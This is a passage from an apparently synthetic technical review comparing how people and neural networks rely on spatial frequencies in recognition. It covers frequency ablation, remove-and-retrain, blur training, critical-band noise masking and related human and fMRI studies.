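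P(c) = 1 − exp[−(c/α)^β]

where α sets the position of the curve and β its steepness. The threshold is the contrast at which P is one half, which works out as α(ln 2)^(1/β).

The correlation between the shape of each model's curve and that of the human curve ranged from 0.31 to 0.86, and no model matched the human curve in both shape and height. The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded, much more in some models than in others. With yes-or-no questions, an observer who says "yes" more readily will seem more sensitive, a problem familiar from human experiments. The fitted curve does not correct for this because it assumes that observers never report a pattern when the contrast is zero.

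The researchers then asked whether a model's sensitivity predicts which frequencies, when removed, most impair its performance. They weakened one band at a time in photographs from Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet categories, and adjusted the filter's strength so that filtering any band changed the pixels by the same amount. Without this adjustment, as in ordinary band-stop curves, a band may look important only because it held more of the picture's energy.

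Hernández-Cámara and colleagues write that all filtered pictures had the same reduction in variance and consequently the same root-mean-square difference from the original. But the reduction in variance equals the squared difference only if the filter removes each band completely. For example, removing a weak band with an energy of 19 lowers the picture's variance by 19 and gives a squared difference of 19. Reducing the amplitude of a strong band with an energy of 100 by 10 per cent also lowers the variance by 19, but gives a squared difference of 1. A squared difference of 19 requires a 44 per cent reduction in amplitude. Whichever measure is matched, the experiment compares removing a whole weak band with weakening a strong one, and the amount of weakening depends on the measure.

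The paper shows results for two models, InternVL3-2B and InternVL3-8B. In both, accuracy fell most when the filter weakened the frequencies at which the model was most sensitive to noise patterns, and the more sensitive model lost more accuracy. Adding noise to the same bands had similar effects. The researchers conclude that models rely most on the frequencies they detect best.

The experiment tentatively links detection with partial necessity. The two models belong to one family, and the researchers picked them as examples with a clear sensitivity peak at middle frequencies. They don't report how strongly the two curves correlate. Middle frequencies may also carry much of the information that separates one Imagenette category from another, in which case removing them would reduce accuracy in almost any competent model, whatever its contrast sensitivity. A model whose sensitivity peaked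 at a different frequency would provide a much better test, because if the link holds, its accuracy should fall most when that frequency is removed.

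## Unfamiliar images and the effect of retraining

A classifier may fail on filtered photographs because it needed the missing frequencies, or because it wasn't trained on images like these. A network that performs well on the kind of image it was trained on may perform badly on other kinds. This ambiguity is the main objection to frequency ablation, and it applies to any method that removes part of a network's input.

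Unfamiliarity with altered images can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. A ResNet-50 that labelled 76.7 per cent of the intact photographs correctly got only 0.5 per cent of the altered ones right. New networks of the same design, trained from scratch on altered photographs, got 63.5 per cent. Most of the information was still in the pictures, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. The gap is probably smaller for a smooth filter, because scattered grey pixels add a lot of high-frequency speckle as well as removing detail.

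### Side effects of filtering and their controls

A high-pass filter removes most of a photograph's contrast along with its coarse structure, because amplitude falls as 1/f. Perfetto, Wilder and Walther (2020), in *Effects of Spatial Frequency Filtering Choices on the Perception of Filtered Images*, measured how much this loss of contrast affects people. They showed 21 young adults greyscale scenes for 53 milliseconds each, followed by a noise pattern, and asked which of six categories each scene belonged to. The low-pass scenes kept frequencies below 1 cycle per degree, and the high-pass scenes kept those above 6. People categorised 48.6 per cent of the low-pass scenes correctly but only 17.3 per cent of the high-pass ones, which is about chance. When the researchers gave every version of a scene the same average brightness and overall contrast, the scores were 52.3 and 53.9 per cent, so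 the advantage of low frequencies had come entirely from contrast.

The high band is weak in ordinary photographs, and a system may rely on it very little for that reason. Equalising contrast amplifies the band, so the test shows how well the system can use it at a strength it doesn't normally have. Both the original and equalised versions are therefore worth testing. Matching how much each filter changes the pixels, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues did, doesn't remove the problem of unfamiliarity either, because two changes of equal size can be unequally familiar.

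Adding the picture's mean back after high-pass filtering controls for lost brightness. Doing this for each colour channel also restores the average colour, but not broad patches of colour such as a blue sky, which are themselves low-frequency. Using greyscale pictures for both training and testing removes colour from the comparison. Filtering only the brightness is less satisfactory, because coarse shapes remain visible in the unfiltered colour.

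A smoother filter removes the ripples that a sharp cutoff produces, but it separates the bands less cleanly. In a second experiment by Perfetto and colleagues, with contrast equalised, 18 people did better on low-pass scenes when the cutoff was abrupt and much better on high-pass scenes when the filter was Gaussian. Two Butterworth filters of intermediate steepness gave no reliable difference. The Gaussian result is probably due to low frequencies leaking through the high-pass filter. That filter kept half the amplitude at 6 cycles per degree and therefore about 4 per cent at 1.5 cycles per degree, ten times as much as the gentler Butterworth filter kept. Photographs have roughly four times as much amplitude at 1.5 cycles per degree as at 6, and equalising the contrast amplifies whatever leaks through. Repeating a test on a network with several filter shapes takes little effort, and a result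 that changes with the shape should not be attributed to frequency.

Some networks have a further problem inside them. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which keep the activity x in each channel within a standard range:

y = γ(x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the activity, γ and β are learned weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network calculates μ and σ² from each batch of pictures during training, then uses stored averages of those values during testing. If a filter weakens the activity, the stored values are wrong for the filtered pictures, and every such layer passes on a badly scaled signal.

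The control is to recalculate μ and σ² from filtered pictures without changing any weights. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, found that this raised a ResNet50's accuracy from 39.2 to 48.7 per cent on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with added noise, blur, weather effects and other damage. As few as 32 pictures can be enough for the recalculation. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) reports gains across 25 network designs, often of about ten points on an error score. Recalculating μ and σ² puts no information back into the pictures, so missing information can't have caused the loss of any accuracy that returns. Most of the damage in ImageNet-C isn't frequency removal, so the gain may differ for filtered pictures. The method doesn't apply to most vision transformers,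 which rescale each picture by its own activity and have no stored values to recalculate.

### Removing and retraining

These controls deal with particular side effects. Retraining is meant to deal with unfamiliarity as a whole. Hooker and colleagues devised their procedure, remove-and-retrain, to check methods that score each pixel by its importance to a network's answer:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test picture.
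2. Replace the highest-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks of the same design from random weights on the altered pictures.
4. Test them on altered pictures, and compare their accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal.

Removing the parts of an image that a good scoring method ranks highest should reduce accuracy faster than removing parts at random, but many popular methods did no better than random. To apply the procedure to frequencies, the researcher chooses a band in advance, filters it out of every image and trains new networks on the filtered images.

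Hooker and colleagues use an artificial example to argue for retraining. Each item in their data was a set of 16 numbers. Four contained a trace of the correct answer, and all 16 contained the same random disturbance, in different amounts, plus a little noise. When the researchers removed the 12 uninformative numbers first, a simple linear model without retraining quickly got worse. Retrained models did not get worse until the researchers started removing the four informative numbers. They conclude that testing without retraining is misleading because it makes useless inputs look important.

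The example also supports the opposite conclusion, because the original model did rely on the 12 numbers and the test without retraining detected this. These numbers carry no information about the answer, but they do carry information about the disturbance. A linear model fitted to all 16 numbers will generally use these 12 to subtract the disturbance from the other four, so removing them spoils the subtraction. The retrained models still worked because they had learned to cancel the disturbance using the remaining numbers.

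When a frequency band is removed from the test images and the network is not retrained, a fall in accuracy reflects both the network's reliance on that band and its unfamiliarity with the filtered images. Accuracy after retraining measures how much useful information the remaining frequencies contain, but retraining also produces a different network. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explaining classifiers' decisions, likewise argues that when pixels are removed, the score after retraining reflects the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

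*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that a map of pixel importance can get a better score without containing more information about the network. Blurring the maps cannot add such information, but it improved their scores in 76 of 81 comparisons. Blurring makes the removed pixels clump together, and removing a clump destroys more of the picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed identified the species with 71 per cent accuracy, compared with 28 per cent when the missing half formed a single rectangle.

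Retraining can make almost any frequency band look dispensable. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) reports that networks trained and tested on severely filtered ImageNet pictures reached over 30 per cent accuracy on low-pass pictures that look like blobs of colour, and 50 per cent on high-pass pictures whose contents are nearly invisible to people. Both ends of the spectrum hold plenty of information about the category, but these results do not show which end a network trained on unfiltered pictures relies on.

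### When each test is informative

Retraining is most informative when the retrained network is less accurate than the original. Suppose a classifier labels 90 per cent of intact pictures correctly, but no network can get above 60 per cent once a certain band of frequencies is removed. The classifier must then be using that band, because the remaining frequencies do not carry enough information to reach 90 per cent. This assumes that retraining found nearly the best use of the remaining frequencies, which is reasonable for a large network with plenty of data but hard to prove.

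Testing a network without retraining it is most informative when accuracy doesn't drop. If the network does as well on filtered images as on intact ones, it didn't need the missing frequencies, and the unfamiliarity of the images evidently had little effect on accuracy.

When a network's accuracy falls without retraining and recovers with it, the cause of the fall is hard to identify. In Jo and Bengio's CIFAR-10 experiment, for example, low-pass filtering added about 18 percentage points to the network's error rate, and retraining removed about 16 of them. Only the remaining 2 reflect information that the lower frequencies couldn't replace. The other 16 may come from reliance on replaceable detail, the unfamiliarity of the filtered images, or the ripples left by a hard-edged mask.

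The best defence of testing without retraining is that it examines the network people want to know about, and that comparisons between networks can hold unfamiliarity roughly constant. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) compares a standard CIFAR-10 network with one trained with a penalty that pushed its sensitivity towards low frequencies. The penalty didn't change the training pictures, so heavily blurred ones were new to both networks. The standard network labelled 18.6 per cent of them correctly and the other 78.3 per cent, which is hard to explain unless the two relied on different frequencies. However, a network pushed towards high frequencies did at least as well on low-pass pictures as the standard network, when it should have done worse. Perhaps any penalty of this kind makes a network more robust in general, in which case part of the 60-point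 gap isn't due to low frequencies.

Another solution is to use a network trained on both filtered and intact pictures, so that neither kind is unfamiliar. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network*, which blurs pictures to imitate a rat's poor eyesight, includes a check of this kind. But such training also changes which frequencies the network relies on.

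### Networks trained on blurred pictures

Much of the research on blur training began with a question about infants. Newborns see very poorly, and their vision sharpens gradually. Children born with dense cataracts miss this stage because their sight is fairly sharp soon after surgery, and many later have trouble judging how the features of a face are arranged. In *Potential downside of high initial visual acuity*, Vogelsang, Gilad-Gutnick and colleagues (2018) suggested that early blur is useful because it makes the visual system combine information over larger areas. When they trained a convolutional network on faces, training on blurred faces and then sharp ones gave it larger receptive fields and the best performance across a range of blur. The reverse order did poorly and training on sharp faces alone did worst, according to the National Eye Institute's *NIH-funded study proposes blurry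 vision in babies may guide brain development* (2018).

Katzhendler and Weinshall (2019), in *Blurred Images Lead to Bad Local Minima*, repeated the experiment and added a network that saw blurred and sharp faces mixed together throughout. It beat the blurred-first network at every level of blur. They also gave two networks the same mixed training, but first trained one of them for 250 extra rounds on blurred faces, and that network did worse. Their explanation is that a network does better on blurred pictures if it has trained on blurred pictures, and that seeing them first has no special benefit.

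Networks can also lose the ability to recognise blurred pictures. Jang and Tong (2021), in *Convolutional neural networks trained with a developmental sequence of blurry to clear*, trained networks in five stages, reducing the blur from 8 pixels to zero. A network trained on faces could still recognise blurred faces at the end. One trained on ImageNet objects correctly labelled 19.2 per cent of the most blurred pictures after the first stage, but only 0.37 per cent after the second, which used half as much blur. Its preferred frequencies also rose. A network's failure on low-pass pictures can therefore depend on what it trained on last, even if it once recognised them reasonably well.

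To prevent this forgetting, Jang and Tong (2024), in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur*, mixed sharp and blurred pictures throughout training. They trained eight network designs in three ways: on sharp pictures only, on a "weak" mix in which 69 per cent of the pictures were sharp and most of the rest only slightly blurred, and on a "strong" mix with equal numbers at 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 pixels of blur. The gratings that the networks' units responded to most had the highest frequencies in networks trained on sharp pictures and the lowest in those trained on the strong mix. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, networks trained on the strong mix classified it by shape over 60 per cent of the time, much more often than those trained only on sharp pictures.

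Training on blurred pictures made them familiar, but it also changed the frequency preference that an ablation is supposed to measure. The benefits extended to some other kinds of image damage, including several types of noise, but not to fog, snow or reduced contrast.

Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated more of human development. They trained a ResNet-50 on pictures altered to match measurements of human eyesight from birth to the age of 25, with each pass through the data representing one to four months of age. Early in training, the pictures were blurred and nearly colourless, with their weakest Fourier components set to zero. All tests used sharp pictures. The researchers measured shape bias, the share of answers that follow an object's shape when shape and texture conflict, which is about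 0.96 in adults. With 1.5 million training pictures, a standard network had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0 per cent. One version of the new training raised these to 0.70 and 65.0 per cent, and another reached a shape bias of 0.83 but lost about four points of accuracy.

They also trained networks with only some aspects of infant vision:

| What matured during training | Shape bias |
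|---|---|
| Nothing (standard training) | 0.34 |
| Acuity | 0.41 |
| Acuity and colour | 0.44 |
| Contrast sensitivity | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.85 |

Lu and colleagues conclude that contrast sensitivity matters much more than blur. The gap is wide, although each figure comes from a single network. The implications for spatial frequency are less clear, because their contrast step also partly filters frequencies. High frequencies are mostly weak in photographs, so deleting weak components removes most of the fine detail but keeps the strongest edges. Ordinary blur weakens strong and weak edges alike. The table may therefore compare two ways of removing high frequencies, one of which preserves outlines.

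When Lu and colleagues shuffled the simulated ages, shape bias was lower than with the natural order, especially in the middle and later parts of training. This result doesn't directly contradict Katzhendler and Weinshall, who measured accuracy on blurred faces rather than the choice between shape and texture.

### Whether people escape the objection

People have had far more practice with blur than most networks. Anything much nearer or farther than their point of focus is blurred, and their peripheral vision is always coarse. In the 2021 study by Jang and Tong, 20 people recognised objects at better than chance with 16 pixels of blur, which leaves little above 2 cycles per image. A network trained on sharp pictures was close to chance at 4 pixels, or about 9 cycles per image. Experience may explain much of this difference. *Training for object recognition with increasing spatial frequency*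 reports that people recognised strongly low-pass pictures well without any practice in the experiment, and that a network trained on a mixture of filtered and unfiltered pictures did about 10 per cent better than the people.

However, people get less everyday practice with blur in central vision than in the periphery. Jang and Tong based their weak mix on estimates of how blurred things are just before people look at them, during tasks such as making a sandwich. Less than 1 per cent of these estimates reached 4 pixels of blur. Heavy blur is therefore probably rare at the centre of gaze, though something like it is always present in the periphery. In the Potsdam experiments, blurring the periphery exaggerated a normal feature of vision, but a blurred patch that followed the eyes through a sharp scene was very unusual. Some of the harm done by central blur could come from this unfamiliarity,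 although people who need glasses have experienced something closer to it.

High-pass scenes, which show light and dark lines on grey, are even stranger. In a third experiment, Perfetto and colleagues redrew them with dark lines on a light background, like a pencil drawing. Accuracy rose from 49.3 to 57.4 per cent, with the same filter and the same overall contrast. The researchers attribute the gain to familiarity. If they are right, tests with ordinary high-pass pictures would underestimate what people can do with fine detail. They admit that the redrawing may also create new low frequencies. For example, it turns a pair of light and dark lines into one dark band, and a cluster of these bands makes a coarse grey patch that a person could use.

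People also adjust during an experiment. Oliva and Schyns's viewers changed which frequency band they reported after seeing just six pictures. Barbot and colleagues (2021) describe a slower change, in which the visual system adapts to blur and becomes more sensitive to the fine detail that blur has weakened. An ordinary network with fixed weights does not adjust in either way. Perfetto and colleagues showed the filter conditions in random order, which makes it harder for people to settle into one way of looking. People may still compensate within a trial if they have time. In *Compensation for Blur Requires Increase in Field of View and Viewing Time*, people moved a window over blurred letters and faces until they recognised them, and they needed a larger window and longer viewing than with sharp ones.

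Researchers cannot retrain a person from birth on images that lack a frequency band. Children born with cataracts are the nearest natural experiment, as Maurer (2017) points out in *Critical Periods Reexamined*, but dense cataracts block all patterned vision, not just fine detail. Practice in adulthood is a weaker substitute. *Spatial Frequency Training Modulates Neural Face Processing* reports that people's brains responded differently to faces after they practised telling coarse gratings apart. This result is notable because such learning often fails to carry over to new pictures, but it does not show whether practice improves recognition of filtered scenes. A closer match to retraining would have people practise on high-pass scenes for several days and then test them on new high-pass scenes. If their scores rose well above those of people who had practised on intact scenes, much of the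 original difficulty would have been due to unfamiliarity.

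## Adding noise to a band instead of removing it

Critical-band masking keeps the whole image and adds noise to one range of frequencies at a time. If noise in a band makes recognition harder, the observer was probably using that band. For people, this is closer to a test of reliance than filtering is, because the information they normally use is still in the image.

### From tones to letters

The method began in hearing research, with the physicist Harvey Fletcher's *Auditory Patterns* (1940). A listener tries to hear a pure tone in a band of noise around the tone's frequency. Widening the band makes the tone harder to hear, but only up to a certain width. Fletcher inferred that people hear the tone through a filter, and that only noise within the filter's range, the critical band, interferes.

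Solomon and Pelli applied the method to letters in *The visual filter mediating letter identification* (1994). A letter contains a wide range of frequencies, so people could in principle recognise it from many of them. Solomon and Pelli added low-pass or high-pass noise with various cutoffs and measured how strong a letter had to be for people to name it.

The analysis assumes that the observer sees the letter through a channel that lets through a proportion G(f) of the noise power at frequency f, and that the energy the letter needs rises in step with the total noise that gets through. For low-pass noise with cutoff c,

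E(c) − E₀ = k ∫₀ᶜ N(f) G(f) df

where E₀ is the energy needed without noise, N(f) is the noise power at each frequency and k is a constant. Raising the cutoff slightly adds noise only at c, so the slope of the curve at c is k·N(c)·G(c). Dividing by the known noise power gives the shape of the channel. High-pass noise gives the same shape from the other end.

The letter channel was narrow, centred near 3 cycles per letter. *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision* (Chung, Legge and Tjan, 2002) gives the 1994 width as about two octaves, but *Critical band masking reveals the effects of optical distortions on the channel* (Young and Smithson, 2014) gives it as one. An ideal observer for the same task relied most on the lowest frequencies, so the channel's lower edge seems to come from human vision and not from the letters.

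Majaj, Pelli and colleagues (2002), in *The role of spatial frequency channels in letter identification*, repeated the experiment with many fonts, alphabets and letter sizes, and found a channel about 1.6 octaves wide. According to Young and Smithson's summary, people kept using the same channel even when the noise fell on it. But when Majaj's group filtered the letters themselves, the channel moved part of the way towards the band the filter had left.

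### Why noise and filters give different answers

These two findings suggest that observers can switch to another band when one is removed, whereas adding noise shows which band they are using. Letters are a good test of this explanation because researchers have used both methods on them.

Gold, Bennett and Sekuler (1999), in *Identification of band-pass filtered letters and faces by human and ideal observers*, filtered ten capital letters so that only one octave remained, and measured people's efficiency relative to an ideal observer. Efficiency was nearly constant for bands centred from 2.2 to 35 cycles per letter, a range of four octaves. People can also recognise letters with very little detail. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher contrast requirements for recognizing low pass–filtered letters*, report 80 per cent accuracy for letters with a low-pass cutoff of 0.9 cycles per letter. Many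 different bands are therefore sufficient for recognising a letter, although masking shows that people rely on one or two octaves when the whole letter is present.

Faces don't follow this pattern, because filtering them can also show that people use only a narrow band. One of Gold's observers could identify faces filtered to a one-octave band only when the band was centred on 8.8 cycles per face, and another only when it was centred on 8.8 or 17.5. The ideal observer could identify the faces in every band, so the other bands also contained enough information, but these people couldn't use it.

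If switching between bands explains the results for letters, strong enough noise in the band people prefer should also make them switch, because a less noisy band eventually becomes more useful. Suppose a letter has equal energy in three bands, and the observer's visual system adds 4 units of noise to the low band, 1 to the middle and 4 to the high. The observer uses whichever band has the least noise, and the energy needed to identify the letter is proportional to the noise in that band.

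| Change to the picture | Noise in low, middle and high bands | Band used | Energy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 1, 4 | Middle | 1 |
| Noise of 2 added to the low band | 6, 1, 4 | Middle | 1 |
| Noise of 2 added to the middle band | 4, 3, 4 | Middle | 3 |
| Noise of 10 added to the middle band | 4, 11, 4 | Low or high | 4 |
| Middle band removed | 4, none, 4 | Low or high | 4 |

For this observer, removing a band has the same effect as adding unlimited noise to it. Moderate noise is more informative because it degrades the band the observer relies on most, but not so much that the observer would do better to stop using it.

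In *Letter identification*, Oruc and Landy tested people with four strengths of masking noise and found that they do switch channels when the noise is strong enough. They argue that Majaj's noise was too weak to cause switching. They also gave an ideal observer internal noise that matched human contrast sensitivity, and it used a narrow channel much as people do. Chung and colleagues likewise found that an ideal observer limited by human contrast sensitivity closely matched people's results for filtered letters. People may therefore use the letter channel simply because it gives them the most useful information, given how well they see each frequency.

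Researchers can check for switching within an experiment by adding the extra energy an observer needs in low-pass noise to the extra energy needed in high-pass noise with the same cutoff. If the observer keeps to one channel, the sum should equal the extra energy needed in white noise, which covers both ranges. The sum will be smaller if the observer moves to the quieter side each time. Oruc, Landy and Pelli ran this check in *Masking reveals channels for second-order letters*, using letters that differed from their background only in texture, and found no switching.

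Young and Smithson combined the two methods. They blurred letters with three simulated optical faults of the eye and then masked them with noise. The most harmful noise was at lower frequencies for the blurred letters than for sharp ones, and the loss of image quality at each frequency didn't fully account for this shift. The faults changed from trial to trial, so people seem able to switch channels without first seeing a run of similar pictures.

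When tested on the same three people, the two methods agreed better than the simple explanation predicts. Hall, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of luminance noise on the object frequencies mediating letter identification*, measured in three ways the contrast needed to name letters. The table gives their results for letters about 1.3 degrees high.

| Method | Centre (cycles per letter) | Width (octaves) |
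|---|---|---|
| Filtered letters on a plain background | 2.6 | 0.67 |
| Filtered letters in white noise | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Whole letters in filtered noise | 3.2 | 2.1 |

The centres of the bands are within about half an octave of one another, and masking gave the widest band. Hall's filters removed frequencies from one end of the spectrum until people needed more contrast, which tests whether those frequencies are necessary, while Gold's left a single octave, which tests whether that octave is sufficient. Much of the apparent conflict between masking and filtering therefore comes from testing different things, and switching explains why the results can differ so much.

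Noise can also change the process it is supposed to measure. For Hall's largest letters, white noise raised the centre of the band by a factor of 1.75. The three observers had co-written the paper, but their results were very similar. In their introduction to a collection of papers on visual noise, Allard, Faubert and Pelli describe this as an open problem for the whole method, since added noise might alter a filter's tuning or bring in a different mechanism.

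### A classifier that cannot switch

An ordinary trained network can't start ignoring a band when it becomes noisy, because its weights are fixed. The adding classifier from earlier, which sums the evidence from two bands, was still right 97.7 per cent of the time without its high band. An observer who could disregard a noisy high band would do equally well. But noise with a standard deviation of 3 in that band lowers the classifier's accuracy to 88.6 per cent, because the classifier still adds the band's value, which is now mostly noise.

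Masking can therefore reveal that a model uses evidence in a band, even when filtering would miss it because another band can replace that evidence. But masking still can't distinguish the loss of evidence from the noise's side effects. The rescaling classifier takes no evidence from its high band, but it divides by the picture's total contrast. Adding noise to that band with an energy of 78 or more lowers every cat's score below the cutoff, so the classifier labels every picture a dog. Noisy pictures, like blurred ones, also differ from the clean photographs a network was trained on.

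### Fourteen people and 76 networks

*Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* applied the method to people and networks, using the same photographs for both. Ajay Subramanian and three colleagues at New York University took 1,100 ImageNet pictures from 16 everyday categories, converted them to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 20 per cent so that strong noise wouldn't push pixels beyond black or white. To each picture they added noise in one of seven octave-wide bands, centred on 1.75, 3.5, 7, 14, 28, 56 and 112 cycles per image. The noise had a standard deviation of 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They used about 31 pictures for each combination of band and strength.

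Fourteen people recruited online did the task on their own computers. They clicked on a cross at the centre of the screen, looked at a picture for as long as they liked and chose one of the 16 categories. The networks ranged from early convolutional designs to vision transformers, and some were trained on far more data than ImageNet contains.

For each band, the researchers found the weakest noise that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent, and converted it to a score:

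| Noise needed to reach 50 per cent | Above 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A higher score means that weaker noise is enough to disrupt recognition. They numbered the bands x = 0 to 6 and fitted a Gaussian curve to the seven scores:

score = A · exp[−(x − μ)² / 2σ²]

The curve's height A gives a peak noise sensitivity of 2^(A−4), and μ gives a centre frequency of 1.75 × 2^μ cycles per image. The bandwidth is the width of the curve at half its height,

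bandwidth = 2σ√(ln 4) ≈ 2.35σ octaves

For people, the bandwidth was 1.0 octave (σ = 0.42) and the centre was 39.6 cycles per image (μ = 4.5), between the bands at 28 and 56. The researchers report wider bandwidths for the networks, from 2.3 to 6.0 octaves. Noise above and below the human band therefore disrupted the networks but left people largely unaffected. The researchers had expected people to need a wider band for photographs than for letters, because real objects and their features vary so much in size. They describe the octave-wide channel as a standard feature of human recognition.

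They also found that networks with narrower channels tended to have a stronger shape bias. Bandwidth alone explained 29 per cent of the differences in shape bias between networks, while bandwidth, centre frequency and peak sensitivity together explained 51 per cent.

Adversarial training gave the opposite result. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a picture, computed to make a model misclassify it, and adversarial training includes pictures altered this way to make a network resist such changes. Among ResNet-50 networks trained against perturbations of increasing strength, the more resistant ones had wider channels, further from the human width. The three channel properties explained 66 per cent of the differences in resistance. The supplement reports no significant relation between bandwidth and resistance among these networks under a more usual attack, about a sixth as strong.

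### How firm the human octave is

The fitted human curve is about 2 in the bands at 28 and 56 cycles per image, and almost zero in the other five. Its peak of 4 lies halfway between the two bands, where nothing was measured. A lower, wider curve with A = 3 passes through the same two values, stays within a tenth of a step of zero in the other bands, and has a bandwidth of 1.3 octaves. With A = 2.5, the bandwidth is nearly 1.8 octaves and the largest error is about a third of a step. The thresholds were measured in whole steps, each a doubling of the noise, so these curves are hard to tell apart from the data. When the researchers fitted each person separately, the average bandwidth was 1.43 octaves, with a standard deviation of 0.54.

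The networks' curves have the same problem. A standard ResNet-50, a ResNet-101 and a ResNet-50 trained partly on altered textures all have the same three fitted values, presumably because their seven scores were identical. With 31 pictures in a condition, an accuracy near 50 per cent has a standard error of about nine percentage points, which could easily shift a threshold by a step. The human averages are more reliable because they combine results from 14 people.

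Some of the published extremes don't match the supplement either. In the main text, the narrowest channel is a vision transformer's, at 2.3 octaves, but in the supplement's fitted values that transformer's channel is 3.5 octaves wide and a large convolutional network's is 2.3. Two other networks in the supplement have channels of 7.7 and 8.9 octaves, wider than the whole range of noise tested. For adversarial training, the available fits give the following widths.

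| Strength of perturbations in training | 0 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth (octaves) | 4.5 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 6.4 |

The channel was widest with the strongest training shown here, but it didn't widen steadily. According to the supplement, the networks trained at strengths of 1, 3 and 5 were less than 50 per cent accurate on low-contrast pictures before any noise was added, so their thresholds can't be measured this way. But the main text reports that the network trained at strength 1 had the widest channel of all, at 6.0 octaves.

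A more general weakness is that this measure of bandwidth also depends on overall tolerance of noise. Anyone who stays above 50 per cent with the strongest noise in a band scores zero there, whether that noise did slight harm or none. People tolerate noise well, so this rule cuts off the edges of their curve. In the fitted values, ResNet-50 fell to 50 per cent at a noise level of about 0.03 in its two most sensitive bands, compared with 0.08 for people. If it tolerated about two and a half times as much noise in every band, its score would fall by 1.4 steps throughout and its apparent bandwidth would shrink from 4.0 octaves to a little under 3. That would still be wider than the human channel, but tolerance alone would account for a quarter or more of the original difference in width.

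The viewing conditions also limit the comparison. Participants sat at uncontrolled distances from their screens, so their channel has no definite value in cycles per degree. They also had unlimited time to look around the picture and reconsider, whereas a network processes it once, and this may have made them more tolerant of noise. The low contrast had little effect on the accuracy of most networks that passed the 50 per cent requirement, although 12 of the original 88 did not pass.

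None of this overturns the main comparison. At 14 and at 112 cycles per image, people stayed above 50 per cent even with the strongest noise, while ResNet-50 fell to that level with roughly half as much. There is good evidence that noise harms networks over a wider range of frequencies than it does people, but the estimate of two to four times the human bandwidth is much less certain.

### Whether the background sets the channel

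A cluttered background might be one reason people use such a narrow band. Someone separating a bird from the branches behind it could concentrate on frequencies that are strong in the bird and weak in the branches. Subramanian, Majaj and Pelli (2024), in *Influence of background on the spatial-frequency channel for object recognition*, tested this by removing the backgrounds, and the median bandwidth rose from 1 octave to about 1.5.

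The direction of the change fits the idea, but its size is hard to judge. Half an octave is about the standard deviation between individuals in the earlier experiment, and a small change in tolerance could widen the measured band by a similar amount. The channel remained fairly narrow even without a background, so clutter can only be part of the explanation.

### The recognition band in the brain

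In *An increasingly efficient narrowband object-recognition channel along the ventral stream*, Subramanian, Tünçok and colleagues (2026) looked for the channel in brain activity. The ventral stream, the pathway that supports object recognition, runs from V1 through V2, V3 and V4 to the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain. Ten people lay in a scanner and watched for colour changes in a central dot while pictures appeared behind it for three seconds each. Some trials showed one of ten photographs, each from a different category, with noise in the same seven bands and at the same strengths as before. Others showed the noise alone.

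The researchers measured two bands in each area. The noise-response band is the range of frequencies at which noise alone produced a strong response. The recognition band is the range at which noise interfered with identifying the photograph from the pattern of activity. A program made this identification by comparing the activity with the average pattern for each of the ten clean photographs and choosing the photograph with the highest correlation.

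| | V1 | Ventral temporal cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-response band | 2 octaves | 5 octaves |
| Recognition band | 2 octaves | 2 octaves |
| Noise power needed to match the response to a photograph | 1 | 256 |
| Noise power needed to halve identification accuracy | 1 | 8 |

The last two rows are relative to V1. The later area responded to noise over a much wider range of frequencies, but the range that disrupted identification stayed the same. The recognition band was centred on about 19 cycles per image in every area. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that V1 sets the width of the channel and that later areas make the signal more resistant to noise.

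An area can evidently respond to a band that has little effect on which picture its activity identifies. The same distinction makes linear probes hard to interpret. However, the noise-response band is based on the average activity of a whole area, while the other band is based on a correlation, which ignores any change that raises all the activity equally. Noise that made the entire ventral temporal cortex slightly more active would widen the noise-response band and leave the other unchanged.

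The second measure is also a weak test of recognition. With only one photograph per category, the program could identify "dog" from the position of a few edges without grouping different dogs together. The similar bandwidths are consistent with the view that V1 sets the channel, but they could also have a common cause, such as the frequencies in which these ten photographs differ most.

The preprint also reanalyses the 2023 behavioural data from the 14 people. It fits a model to their accuracy in every condition, instead of reducing each band to a threshold in whole steps. It defines bandwidth as the range over which the noise power needed to halve accuracy is no more than twice its lowest value. By this measure, the human channel is 1.5 octaves wide, and its centre moves from 40 cycles per image to between 14 and 19. This is a shift of an octave or more in the same data, which is a good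 reason not to give much weight to the exact position of either peak.

The change of definition can't explain the wider estimate, since the new definition would make the 2023 human curve only 0.4 octaves wide. It would also narrow ResNet-50's old curve from 4.0 octaves to about 1.9. The preprint's comparison of 1.5 octaves for people with around four for networks therefore mixes two definitions. The channel's position also varies with picture size, which *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes* (Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) examines for photographs.

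### One grating at a time

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, by Yin and colleagues (2019), divides the noise much more finely. It adds a single grating to every test picture and records the network's error rate:

altered picture = picture + r · v · U(i, j)

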